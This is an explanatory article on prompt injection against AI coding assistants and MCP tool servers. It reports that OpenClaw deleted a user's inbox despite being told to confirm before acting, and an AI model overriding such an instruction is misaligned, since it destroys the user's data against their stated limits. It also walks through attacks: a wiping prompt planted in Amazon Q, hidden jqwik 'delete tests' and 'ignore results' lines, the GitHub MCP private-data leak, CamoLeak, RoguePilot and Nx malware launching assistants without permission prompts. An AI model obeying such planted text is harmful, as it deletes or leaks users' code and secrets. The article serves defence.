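# Prompt injection in AI coding assistants and their Model Context Protocol integrations

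## How coding assistants, tools and prompt injection work

A coding assistant, such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and call outside services on a developer's behalf. Developers use these assistants to fix bugs, write tests and review changes. Much of the text the assistants read during this work comes from people the developer has never met, such as those who file issues, maintain libraries or own web pages. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow the instructions of whoever wrote the text instead of the user's. In a plain chatbot this may lead to a wrong answer, but it can make a coding assistant delete a directory or send private code to the attacker, because the program that feeds the text to the model also carries out the model's requests.

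### One turn of a coding assistant

The model only takes in and produces text, and the surrounding program does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this arrangement for Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs on a developer's own machine. Other coding assistants share the basic pattern.

Suppose a developer types a request to fix the bug described in issue 12. Before the model receives that sentence, the program and OpenAI's server build a prompt around it. For Codex the prompt contains:

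- a system message, which the server controls
- definitions of the tools the model may call
- general instructions for the model in use, which normally ship with the program
- a message describing the file and network limits on commands, and when to ask the user for permission
- the user's own standing instructions, if there are any
- guidance gathered from several sources, including instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which a project uses to tell assistants how to work on it
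- the current folder and the type of command shell
- the developer's request

Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex gives the guidance it gathers the "user" role, the same role as the prompt the developer typed. An instruction file that a stranger committed to a repository can therefore have the same priority as the developer's own prompt. This is one reason some assistants show a trust dialog before they work in an unfamiliar folder.

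The model now produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request that the program do something. In this example, the first call might fetch issue 12. The program checks the call against its permission settings, then runs it, refuses it or shows the user a permission prompt. If the call runs, the program appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. After receiving the issue text, the model may make further calls to open a file, then run the tests, then edit some code. Bolin notes that a single turn could involve hundreds of tool calls. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further call.

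Each new prompt copies the previous one exactly and adds to the end, a design OpenAI chose so the server can reuse earlier computation. A sentence planted in issue 12 is therefore still in the prompt at the fiftieth tool call, and when the developer makes an unrelated request later in the same conversation. When the conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version, which may or may not preserve the sentence's effect.

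The sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. These limits apply even if the model disregards the text in its prompt that describes them. In Codex, the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools that the user has connected from elsewhere need their own safeguards.

### What the Model Context Protocol adds

Most of those tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for linking models to outside tools and data. By 2026, when the US National Security Agency published its guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, MCP had become the de facto standard for this.

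The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three participants. The host is the application the developer uses, such as Visual Studio Code or Claude Code. The server is a program that offers tools or data. The host creates a separate client to hold its connection to each server. A server can run on the developer's machine, like the standard filesystem server, or on someone else's, like the server for the error-monitoring service Sentry. Servers can offer tools, which are functions the model may call; resources, which are data such as file contents or a database's layout; and prompts, which are reusable templates.

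In the 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, which the Agentic AI Foundation described in September as the latest, the client asks each server for a list of its tools. According to the protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema defining its parameters, which can have their own descriptions. The host typically merges the lists from all its servers into one and gives that to the model. Bolin's example prompt lists a weather tool from an MCP server alongside Codex's own shell tool, in the same format. The server's author wrote the weather tool's description, and the model reads it before calling any tool. Tool poisoning exploits this by hiding instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters.

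When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments, and the server sends back a result. The result can contain text, images, audio, links or embedded files, and the host passes it to the model. The host also passes along error messages, as the specification recommends, so that the model can correct its call and try again. Both results and error messages can therefore let someone other than the user add content to the prompt.

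The Model Context Protocol is designed to isolate servers. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the host controls whatever passes between them. This separates the servers as programs, but it does much less to stop one server's output from affecting how the model uses another, because the model reads what all of them send. For example, text returned by a server for public issues can lead the model to call a second server that holds private documents, even if neither server is faulty or hostile.

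The host is responsible for stopping such a call. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that the host show the user a call's inputs before sending them, but these are only recommendations to host developers. The NSA, quoting the protocol's own documentation, points out that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Two products that support MCP may therefore offer quite different protection, so support for the standard is poor evidence that an assistant is secure.

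A local server usually runs with the developer's authority. In the common arrangement, the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine, and under the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* the two may hold equivalent privileges. The maintainers state that a malicious server can already run any code simply because the user started it, and that this way of connecting "is not a sandbox". Security guidance for the protocol recommends that clients warn users of this and start local servers with restricted access to files and the network. Without such restrictions, a small utility installed to look up documentation can typically read the same private keys and source folders as the developer's own account. A remote server does not get this access to the machine. Its reach depends on the accounts and tokens the user has granted it, which for a code-hosting service may include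 every private repository the developer can open.

### Direct and indirect injection

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), links the coinage to a September 2022 post by the software developer Simon Willison. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) instead credits a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro. At the time, the vulnerability concerned fairly simple applications, in which a developer added a stranger's text to some instructions, sent both to a model, and treated the answer as though the stranger's text could not have changed the task.

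In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters instructions into the application's own input, for example by typing them into a customer-service chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the application and plants instructions in something it will read later. In David C's example, a recruiting system scores CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues worked out the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which showed that attackers could compromise applications built on language models by placing malicious content in outside sources.

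Indirect prompt injection is the main concern for coding assistants because the person typing is normally the developer, who has no reason to attack their own machine. Outside text can still enter the prompt, for example when a developer pastes in an error message from a forum or an automated workflow copies in the title of a new issue.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to break its maker's rules, for instance to explain how to make a weapon, whereas in prompt injection a third party works against the user. Both may use similar wording, disguise a request by encoding it, or claim a false authority. But training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives limited protection against prompt injection, because an injected request may be one that developers make every day, such as to delete a build folder,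 read a configuration file or open a pull request. It is harmful because it came from someone other than the user.

Malware in a dependency differs from prompt injection, though one package can contain both. Malicious code does its damage when a computer runs it, whether or not a language model is involved. Injected text has no effect until a model reads it and acts on it through tools the user installed on purpose. A scanner that looks for malicious code will not necessarily flag an English sentence in a README file, and a library's documentation page can deliver an injection even if the developer never installs the library. A hostile local MCP server can pose both threats, because it runs its own code with the user's privileges and also writes text that the model reads. Protecting the model from that text would not stop the code from running.

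### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites. A form asks for a surname, and a careless program pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the surname separately, so the database treats the surname as a value and never as part of the command, whatever characters it contains.

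David C argues that the comparison misleads people, because a language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. The prompt reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, numbers that stand for pieces of text, and the model predicts what comes next. The roles in Codex's prompt mark some parts of that sequence as more important than others, and training can make a model more likely to follow those marks but can't guarantee that it will. David C sees current research on detecting injection attempts, training models to put instructions above anything in the data, and marking which text is data as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. He thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He bases this argument on how models work and offers no measurements, but it explains why he distrusts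 filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

Coding makes the difficulty worse because the text of a bug report is supposed to influence what the assistant does, whereas a surname in a database query should not influence the command. If the report says that the fault appears only when the cache is switched off, a good assistant switches the cache off and runs the tests. A hostile report can likewise present its instruction as a step to perform before the bug can be fixed. An assistant that ignored every suggestion in the material it read would be safe from this attack, but it would fix few bugs. Maloyan and Namiot argue more generally that the ability to follow natural-language instructions makes a model both useful and vulnerable.

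In comparing the two kinds of injection, Maloyan and Namiot state that prompt injection has no known architectural fixes. That is true of the model alone but too strong for the whole system. Their survey also reports on CaMeL, which surrounds the model with ordinary program code that restricts what untrusted data can affect, and which provides provable security on 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo test suite. David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", the established term for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. An ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, but he considers a language model inherently confusable, so the designer has to limit what it can do, using safeguards that do not themselves depend on a language model.

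To estimate the damage an injection could do, David C proposes assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. To limit the damage, he passes on an idea from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Anyone can file an issue on a typical public project, so under a strict version of this rule, a coding assistant that had read one could do only what a stranger can, which is read the public code and post comments. Few developers would accept that for everyday work, and most practical defences allow more than that but less than full access.

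### Where planted text gets in

Applying either rule requires knowing who can write into the prompt. Maloyan and Namiot give the most detailed account, based on 78 studies they selected from 183 search results. They classify attacks by how the text arrives, what form it takes, and whether it spreads or persists. How the text arrives is the most useful property for someone securing an assistant, because each route has a different set of possible authors. The table lists their routes and adds the likely authors.

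| Route | What carries the text | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Direct input | The prompt itself | Anyone who types into it, or whose text someone pastes into it |
| Repository | Issues, pull requests, code comments, instruction files | On a public project, usually anyone for issues and pull requests; for files, whoever can commit, or the owner of a project the developer downloads |
| Documentation | README files, interface references, package manifests | Maintainers of libraries, publishers of packages |
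| Web | Search results, documentation sites | Anyone who can publish a page or break into one |
| MCP | Tool descriptions, tools that change after approval, tools with look-alike names | Publishers of MCP servers |
| Transport | Intercepted or redirected traffic between client and server | An attacker with a position on the network |

The survey also ranks attackers by capability. Attackers at the lowest level can only post content and have no access to private repositories. Those at the next level can also publish MCP servers or extensions, and the most capable can interfere with network traffic. The lowest level is enough for most of the attacks in the repository, documentation and web rows, so an attacker may need only a free account on a code-hosting site.

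Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that some of the categories overlap. For example, their survey classifies a poisoned tool description as an attack on the protocol, but it is also indirect prompt injection by the usual definition, because it is text by an outsider that the model reads while working. Instructions can also appear in a screenshot, and some attacks contain no explicit instruction but alter the surrounding code so that the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. Some injections work only once, while others get the assistant to change its own settings or memory, so that the effect outlasts the conversation. A few can spread, for example by having the assistant put the same text into pull requests on other projects.

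The survey is a better source for this vocabulary than for numbers. Its abstract gives 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but its introduction gives 31 and 12. Maloyan and Namiot also write that 73% of "tested platforms" fail to enforce at least one trust boundary. However, they say they took attack and defence results from earlier publications without replicating any, and they compare only five products.

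### The lethal trifecta, and why deletion needs less

Whether planted text can do harm depends on what else the assistant can access and do. Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. When an assistant has all three, an outsider can use planted text to instruct it to fetch private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this particular kind of theft.

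Coding assistants tend to have all three from the start. The private data is the source code itself, often with passwords and access keys in nearby files. Untrusted content comes in by the routes in the table. Data can leave through a shell command that contacts a website, a pull request on a public repository, or any connected service that accepts text. MCP makes it easy to assemble this combination by accident, because a user may add one server that reads public issues, another that searches company documents and a third that posts messages, each reasonable on its own. The combination appears only in the merged tool list, so finding it requires checking the whole configuration.

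File deletion is a simpler attack because it needs only untrusted content and a destructive tool. Most coding assistants can run shell commands, which gives them such a tool. The attacker does not have to know what the files contain, and no data has to leave the machine. For example, an assistant working offline on a downloaded project, in a folder with no secrets, lacks two of the three elements of the trifecta. A line planted in the project's README could still lead it to erase a week of unsaved changes in another folder, if its permissions extend that far.

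Cutting off the network is therefore a strong measure against theft, but it doesn't protect files the assistant can already reach. A backup can restore those files but doesn't help once a key has leaked. Under Meta's related "Rule of Two", which Maloyan and Namiot recommend, an assistant should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive data, or it can change things or communicate externally. An assistant with the first and third complies with the rule, but deletion requires only those two, so the rule doesn't prevent it.

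## How injected text gets files deleted

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test. The assistant runs the test suite, and the output includes a sentence, written by a library's author, telling the model to delete a data folder before it continues. The developer loses the data only if the sentence reaches the prompt, the model acts on it, the tool it picks can delete the folder, the surrounding program allows the call, and no other copy exists.

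### From planted text to lost files

The injected sentence reaches the prompt because the assistant needs to read test output. The developer could have kept it out by staying on a reviewed version of the library instead of accepting every update automatically. A filter on tool results might also catch it, but build output contains many harmless sentences about cleaning folders, and the filter would have to distinguish those from the injected one.

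For the attack to work, the model then has to treat the sentence as part of the repair. Training may lead it to ignore the sentence or warn the user, especially when the request is as strange as deleting the tests it is supposed to fix, but as David C argued, training can't guarantee this. Preventing text in tool results from determining the next action is a stronger safeguard, though it limits what the assistant can do.

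The damage a tool call can do depends on the tool. A shell command can delete any file the developer's account can delete, unless a sandbox confines it to certain folders. A file-editing tool may work only inside the project. A call to a cloud service can delete a remote database, which limits on local file access won't prevent, but restricted credentials can. If the assistant's database login is read-only, the database will reject the deletion regardless of what led the model to request it.

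Before running the call, the program checks it against its permission settings. Many programs let certain commands run without asking the user, which is risky if they identify those commands by name. The `find` command, for example, normally searches for files but can also delete the ones it finds. In October 2025, AWS acknowledged prompt injection problems in its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, involving commands such as `find`, `grep` and `echo` that ran without the user's confirmation (*Amazon Q Developer and Kiro*, 2025). It is safer for the program to ask before deleting or overwriting anything, and to show the full path of whatever would be lost. Some programs also check for uncommitted work before running a destructive command.

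If the call runs, the only protection left is a copy that the assistant could not reach.

### The Amazon Q release of July 2025

In July 2025 an attacker got a prompt with instructions to delete files into an official release of Amazon Q Developer's extension for Visual Studio Code. AWS explains in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the configuration of the extension's build service contained a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

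The code that a hacker planted in Amazon's AI coding agent contained a prompt for the model. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the prompt told the model that it had file tools and a command shell, and that its goal was to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. For an AWS customer, these could include any server or database that the developer's credentials allow them to delete. The hacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater".

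INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) describes code that ran whenever the extension started and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line assistant. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces the description from the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue. Unlike a sentence planted in an issue or a test log, the prompt would have arrived as the request itself, so training a model to distrust instructions in files and tool results would not in itself have made it reject the prompt. Code that starts an assistant may also be able to choose its permission settings, so a permission prompt might not have appeared.

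The call never succeeded, because the attacker's code contained a syntax error. AWS's security team found the error when it inspected the code, and AWS cites it as the basis for saying that the code changed no services or customer environments. The catalogue entry gives the same account, but vendors often supply the text of such entries, so it may not be independent confirmation. 404 Media also judged the actual risk of wiped computers to be low. The model never received the prompt, so it is not known whether it would have followed it.

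AWS confirms that the malicious code went out with the extension but gives no number of installations. The extension's total installations would not show how many included the code, because they count every version. AWS's account also changed over two days. It first said that someone had "attempted" an unapproved modification and that the issue had not affected end users, but its 25 July update made clear that customers had received the code.

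AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0 from distribution. Existing installations of 1.84.0 still contain the code, and AWS wants users to remove all of them, including copies adapted by other projects. INCIBE rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.1 out of 10 on the current scale. That score reflects the fact that the code was inert, and a working version would have deserved a much higher score.

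A token limited to what the build needed would have prevented the attack, and requiring a second person to approve each change before release might have too. Users could have limited the damage by running the command-line assistant in a sandbox, with cloud credentials that lacked deletion rights. None of these safeguards stopped the code, and the attacker's mistake protected customers.

### A maintainer's protest: jqwik, May 2026

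In the second case, the injected text came from the code's legitimate owner, Johannes Link, who develops jqwik, an open-source library for testing Java programs. On 25 May 2026 he published version 1.10.0, which printed an order to disregard earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code during every test run. According to *protestware for coding agents* (2026), the library then sent a control sequence that erases the current line on a terminal. A person watching the tests there would not see the text, but it stayed in saved build logs, code editors' test panels and the output that a coding assistant receives.

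Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, noticed the line two days later, after an automatic dependency updater had brought in the new version. An assistant asked to repair a failing build reads this output. According to the same article, common security scanners look for signs such as network calls, file writes and disguised code, so they would miss a short line of plain text. The package would also pass checks on its origin, because the real maintainer had released it through his normal process.

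Open-source developers have sabotaged their own packages in protest before. In early 2022 the maintainer of the popular JavaScript packages colors and faker replaced them with infinite loops, and another package, node-ipc, began overwriting files on computers with Russian or Belarusian addresses. The code in those packages did the damage directly, whereas jqwik only printed a sentence.

Link considers generative AI unethical and believes a project is entitled to oppose it. He called the printed line "openly communicated resistance". Jacobs adds in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents* that Link had earlier argued that the technology's harms, from environmental damage to misinformation, outweigh its benefits. The technology site OSnews took his side in *Open source project contains hidden instruction for "AI" agents*, arguing that people who let an AI system build someone else's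 code into their work without knowing what it does have only themselves to blame.

Batllet objected to Link's unqualified order to delete, which came with no warning to the user and no way to opt out, because it would harm the person whose work the assistant destroyed. He did not object to Link discouraging AI use. Хакер's *Разработчик внедрил в свой код вредоносный промпт для борьбы с ИИ* (2026) reports that HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, could understand a maintainer nudging users but thought Link had gone too far by hiding the message and by targeting tests that users had written themselves.

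Link may have been less open than his phrase suggests. The release notes for 1.10.0 strongly discouraged using the library with coding assistants, but the security company Snyk found that they did not at first mention the hidden output, and Link described it only after the complaints. A user who read the original notes would have known his policy, but not that he was trying to enforce it by having their tests deleted. Batllet's criticism therefore seems right. A ban in the licence or the documentation would have expressed the same objection without risking anyone's files.

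There is little evidence that the line caused any deletions. Batllet reported that Claude Code recognised the instruction and ignored it. *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, an article on the Romanian site Playtech.ro that relays a story from The Register, states that several assistants did remove files, but it names no assistant or affected project. Claude Code's refusal doesn't show that other models would refuse, particularly if the text had been less blatant.

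Link has since softened the message. According to the user guide for jqwik 1.10.1, the library now prints an instruction for AI systems not to use it and to ignore all results from its tests. The line stays visible in terminals unless the user hides it. The new message no longer threatens files, but it is still an injection. An assistant that obeyed it could disregard a failing test and report that the code works.

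### Flaws in Anthropic's Git MCP server

A tool can also delete more than its description suggests. In January 2026 the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in the Git MCP server that Anthropic maintains as an example for other developers. Most developers use Git to record versions of their code, and the server lets a model inspect and change Git repositories through tool calls.

The server did not properly check the values that a model put into those calls. One flaw let calls reach repositories other than the one the user had specified, and another let a call create a repository in any folder. The third let a call that should only have compared versions erase the contents of a file outside the repository. An attacker did not need access to the machine, because text that the model read, such as a README file, could influence those values.

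A permission prompt gives poor protection here because a user who sees a request to compare two versions has no reason to expect a deletion. Updating the server fixes these particular flaws. Sandboxing the server itself would also have confined the overwriting to permitted folders, even if no one knew about the bug.

### Deletions that nobody planned

Assistants also delete data when there is no attacker. In February, Willison (2026) quoted a user of OpenClaw, a personal assistant program that can act on the user's accounts. The user had told it to "confirm before acting", then watched it delete their inbox. They could not stop it from their phone and had to run to the computer it was on. OpenClaw is not a coding assistant, and it deleted emails rather than files, but a coding assistant with shell access can fail in the same way.

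The user's instruction was only text for the model to follow, whereas a permission check in the surrounding program would have blocked each deletion until the user approved it, even if the model had lost track of the instruction. This check works equally well against an attacker, and so do sandboxes, credentials without deletion rights, and backups, because none of them depends on why the model made the call. A stop button that works from another device would also help in both cases.

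Screening incoming text, vetting libraries and checking who published a package help only against hijacking, so even a perfect injection filter would not have helped the OpenClaw user. Permission checks and backups guard against accidents and also provide much of the protection against hostile deletion, so someone who has suffered only accidents might reasonably start with them.

To tell an injected deletion from an accidental one, the developer can search the assistant's record of the session for the first mention of the deletion. If it appears in a file or tool result before the model proposes it, an injection is likely. If the model proposed it first, an accident is more likely, although the search could miss injected text that was hidden in an image or lost when the program condensed the conversation.

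### What can be recovered

Suppose a developer pushes a commit (a saved version of the project) to her team's server at 9:00. By 14:00 she has made two more commits but hasn't pushed them. Since then she has edited two existing files, staged one of the edits (marked it for the next commit), and created a new file that Git is not tracking. The project's cloud database has a snapshot from 02:00. At 15:10 the assistant follows a planted instruction and deletes the project's files, the branch on the server and the database.

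Her chances of recovering the files depend mainly on whether she still has the hidden `.git` folder, where Git keeps the project's history on her machine. The folder survives if the command removed only the visible files, but not if it removed the whole project folder.

| What she lost | If the `.git` folder survives | If the `.git` folder is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Commit pushed at 9:00 | Restore it from local history | Get it from a colleague's up-to-date copy, or ask the hosting service to restore the branch |
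| Two unpushed commits | Restore them from local history | Backup only |
| Staged edit | Restore it from Git's staging area | Backup or the editor's own file history |
| Unstaged edit | Git has only the older version; backup or editor history for the edit | Backup or editor history |
| New, untracked file | Backup or editor history | Backup or editor history |
| Branch on the server | Push it again from local history | A colleague's copy or the hosting service |
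| Cloud database | A snapshot that survived the deletion | The same |

In the worst case she has no backup and loses everything since 9:00, or six hours and ten minutes of work. An hourly backup that ran at 15:00 would reduce that to ten minutes. Restoring the database from the snapshot would still lose thirteen hours and ten minutes of changes, which Git can't recover. Services that continuously save a log of changes can often restore a database to within minutes of the deletion. But some providers delete a database's automatic backups along with it unless the owner has chosen to keep them.

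An assistant can also destroy work by resetting a branch to an older commit. The newer commits disappear from view, but Git keeps a local log of where the branch used to point, and by default it keeps the entries for abandoned commits for 30 days. A staged edit may survive for about two weeks as an object without a filename. If the reset overwrites an unstaged edit, Git has no copy of it. Recovery is not certain after an attack, because an assistant with shell access could also clear the log and the leftover objects.

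### Backups and checks to have in place

The example points to a few preparations, roughly in order of how much they save for the effort:

- Commit before giving the assistant a task, and push the commit to a server where the assistant's credentials cannot delete branches or overwrite their history.
- Back up the project folder at least hourly, including files that Git ignores, such as local settings. Keep the backup where the developer's ordinary account can't erase it. A synchronised folder is a poor substitute, because it may copy the deletion.
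- Give the assistant its own clone of the repository. Git's "worktree" feature creates a second working folder more cheaply, but both folders share one history, so damage to it affects both.
- Turn on deletion protection for cloud databases, keep snapshots under a separate account, and give the assistant a read-only login unless the task requires more.
- Restore a file and a database from these copies occasionally, since a backup that nobody has tested may not work.

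Before each session, the developer should also check which cloud credentials are active in the shell. A login left over from an earlier task can turn a local mistake into the loss of a production database.

### Signs to look for afterwards

After a suspected attack, the developer should stop the assistant and copy what remains of the project folder before repairing anything, because Git's routine cleanup can remove objects she still needs. Git's list of changed files will show missing tracked files, but not missing ignored files or anything deleted outside the project. To find those, she needs to compare the disk with a backup.

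On the server, the main signs of damage are deleted branches and rewritten histories. The cloud provider's audit log may show deletion requests under the developer's name at times when she made none. A test suite that suddenly passes with fewer tests than before is also worth checking, because the jqwik message contained an instruction to delete tests. Searching saved build logs for sentences addressed to an AI system can reveal text that the terminal hid. For Amazon Q, the check is whether version 1.84.0, or an extension derived from it, is still installed.

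If the search turns up planted text, the developer should restore the files and also replace any passwords and keys the assistant had access to, even if the logs don't show that they left the machine. An assistant that could delete the files could usually read them too.

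## How repository code and secrets are sent out

Exfiltration means sending private data to a place the attacker can read. It requires a source, a carrier and an exit. The source is the data the attacker wants, such as private code, an access token, or the environment variables where many programs keep their passwords. The carrier is the assistant's context, which is the whole prompt at that point in the conversation. The exit is an action that gives the attacker access to the data, such as opening a public pull request or sending a web request.

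### Sources, the carrier and exits

Private data often enters the model's context during ordinary work. An assistant that has just repaired a database login, for example, has probably read the file containing the password. If the data isn't in the context yet, the planted text has to make the model fetch it, and a watchful user may notice the extra tool calls.

Once the context contains both the data and the planted text, the model can copy the data into the arguments of its next tool call. It can also summarise, translate or encode the data first, so a filter that searches outgoing text for the exact characters of a known key will miss a key the model has rewritten.

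Some ways to send out code and secrets are easy to recognise because people normally use them to publish or send things, such as a commit to a public repository or a message through a connected chat service. A tool that only fetches web pages can also send data out, although it appears only to read, because a web address can contain data and the server at that address can record every request it receives. Image addresses can carry data in the same way, and the model doesn't need a tool call to use them. It writes an answer that refers to an image, and the program displaying the answer has to request the image in order to show it.

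Whether an action leaks data also depends on who can read the result. Strangers can't read data committed to a private repository, but a contractor with access can, and so can anyone else if the company later makes the repository public.

### The GitHub MCP server: three permitted calls

GitHub's official MCP server lets a model read and change repositories through tool calls. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used it to leak private data from a demonstration account. The account had a public repository with a Pac-Man game and several private ones with personal projects. They connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, running Claude 4 Opus.

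The researchers, acting as the attacker, filed an issue on the public Pac-Man repository with instructions to collect information about the project's author and publish it. They then acted as the owner and asked Claude to look at the project's open issues. Claude read the planted issue and the private repositories, then opened a pull request on the public repository. Anyone could read the pull request, which contained details of the private repositories, the owner's salary, and the owner's plan to move to South America.

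| Tool call | Why the account's permissions covered it | Effect on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public project's issues | Anyone may read them, and the owner had asked for it | None, since the issues were already public |
| Read the private repositories | The server uses the owner's account, which can open them | The owner's data reaches the owner's own assistant |
| Open a pull request on the public project | The owner can write to the project | Usually harmless, since developers do this every day |

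A permission system that checks each call separately would allow all three calls, because the harm came from their sequence. The first call let a stranger influence the other two, and the second put private data into the context the model used to write the third. The attacker never had access to the private repositories and didn't need to steal a password or token.

To block the attack, a program has to take earlier calls into account. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that allows one repository per session, which would have stopped the second call because the session had already accessed the public project. The rule would also stop a developer from using one session to change both a library and the application that uses it, if they are in separate repositories. And it wouldn't prevent an assistant working on a single private repository from leaking its contents through a web request. If the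 server's token had covered only the Pac-Man project, the model could not have used the server to read private repositories.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. An attentive owner could have refused the second call, because a request about public issues gives no reason to open private repositories. The prompt is therefore more useful here than in the Git MCP server case, where a deletion looked like a comparison. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow a tool and then stop watching.

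Invariant Labs says that GitHub alone can't fix the problem by patching its MCP server, because the server's code has no flaw. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports that the attack exploited no server bug. GitHub could still reduce the damage by giving the server narrower access by default, but a single request doesn't show whether the owner or a stranger's text prompted it.

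The demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would succeed, since the researchers give no success rate and report no victims. They also sell the kind of monitoring they recommend, and they say many injection detectors miss this attack but don't name any. Their point about permissions doesn't depend on any of this, because the account's permissions allowed the calls whichever model made them.

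### Exits in a database, a chat window and an editor

Supabase hosts databases for application developers and publishes an MCP server that lets an assistant query them. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated a leak through this server, using a support system in which customers submit tickets and a developer asks Cursor to list the latest ones. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the company's explanation that the assistant connected with a role that bypasses row-level security, the database rules that control which rows each user may see. One ticket contained instructions to read private data and write it into a text field that the attacker could see. Because the private data and the text field were in the same database, blocking the developer's machine from contacting unknown websites would not have stopped the leak.

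Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but concedes that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case. The distinction matters little to someone whose data leaks. Supabase offers a read-only mode, which would have blocked this route, and settings that limit the server to one project or to certain groups of tools. It had also wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions inside them, and had experimented with models that classify dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

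Even in read-only mode, the model can read private rows, and another tool in the same assistant can send them out. Supabase therefore advises developers never to connect an assistant to production data, and to use a development database or an anonymised copy instead. It admits that many people who build applications with AI have only a production database. Supabase says that no customer has reported a leak through MCP, but such a leak could easily go unnoticed because it would consist of valid queries over the developer's own connection.

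Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack that used a series of images to send data out of GitHub Copilot Chat, the assistant built into GitHub's website. Legit researcher Omer Mayraz found the attack in June 2025 and rated its severity 9.6 out of 10. The attacker put instructions in a pull request's description, hidden from anyone reading the page. When another user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot worked with that user's permissions, which included access to their private repositories. GitHub restricted which images a page could load, but Mayraz leaked data through images that it permitted. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that he obtained access keys for Amazon's cloud and details of undisclosed vulnerabilities.

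GitHub had fixed the flaw by 14 August, before Legit Security published it in October, by disabling all images in Copilot Chat. This stopped attackers from using images to send data out, but it did not prevent the injection itself. Mayraz had also shown two attacks that don't need images, in which planted text could make Copilot recommend a malicious package or offer a link that would send private data to the attacker if the user clicked it.

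RoguePilot, which Orca Security disclosed in February 2026, affected GitHub Codespaces, a service that gives developers a ready-made workspace in the cloud. When a developer opened a Codespace from an issue, the service automatically gave Copilot the issue's description as a prompt. Copilot therefore received an outsider's text as the request itself, much as Amazon Q would have received the prompt planted in its release.

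Orca Security found a way to use Copilot to steal a workspace's GitHub token, which can usually read and change the repository. Copilot should have had access only to files in the project folder, but Orca found a way around that limit. The editor automatically downloads a description of a data file's expected format from any web address the file names. Copilot only had to create a file with the token in that address, and the editor sent the token out when it requested the description. A user watching for network commands would have seen only a new file. An attacker with the token could take over the repository.

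GitHub patched the vulnerability after Orca Security reported it, according to SecurityWeek. Orca Security recommends that vendors stop prompting assistants automatically with text from issues, restrict automatic downloads, and issue tokens with narrower access and shorter lifetimes. Cursor had already turned the download feature off by default after it was used to send data out, but the feature was still on by default in Codespaces. When a researcher finds a way to send data out of one product, other products with the same editor features may need the same fix.

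### The Nx compromise: malware that calls the assistant

On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, on the npm package registry. Kurmi (2025) reports in *s1ngularity* that these versions appeared at about 22:32 UTC and stayed up for just over five hours. Wiz, a cloud security company that investigated the attack, reports in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* that the attacker had stolen the project's publishing token through a vulnerable automated workflow on GitHub.

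The malware collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens with ordinary code. It also checked the machine for the command-line assistants Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission prompts turned off and told it to list files likely to contain secrets. The malware then published what it had gathered in a new public repository on the victim's GitHub account. Wiz thinks the attacker chose this method to avoid setting up any servers. Anyone who found the repository could also download the stolen data.

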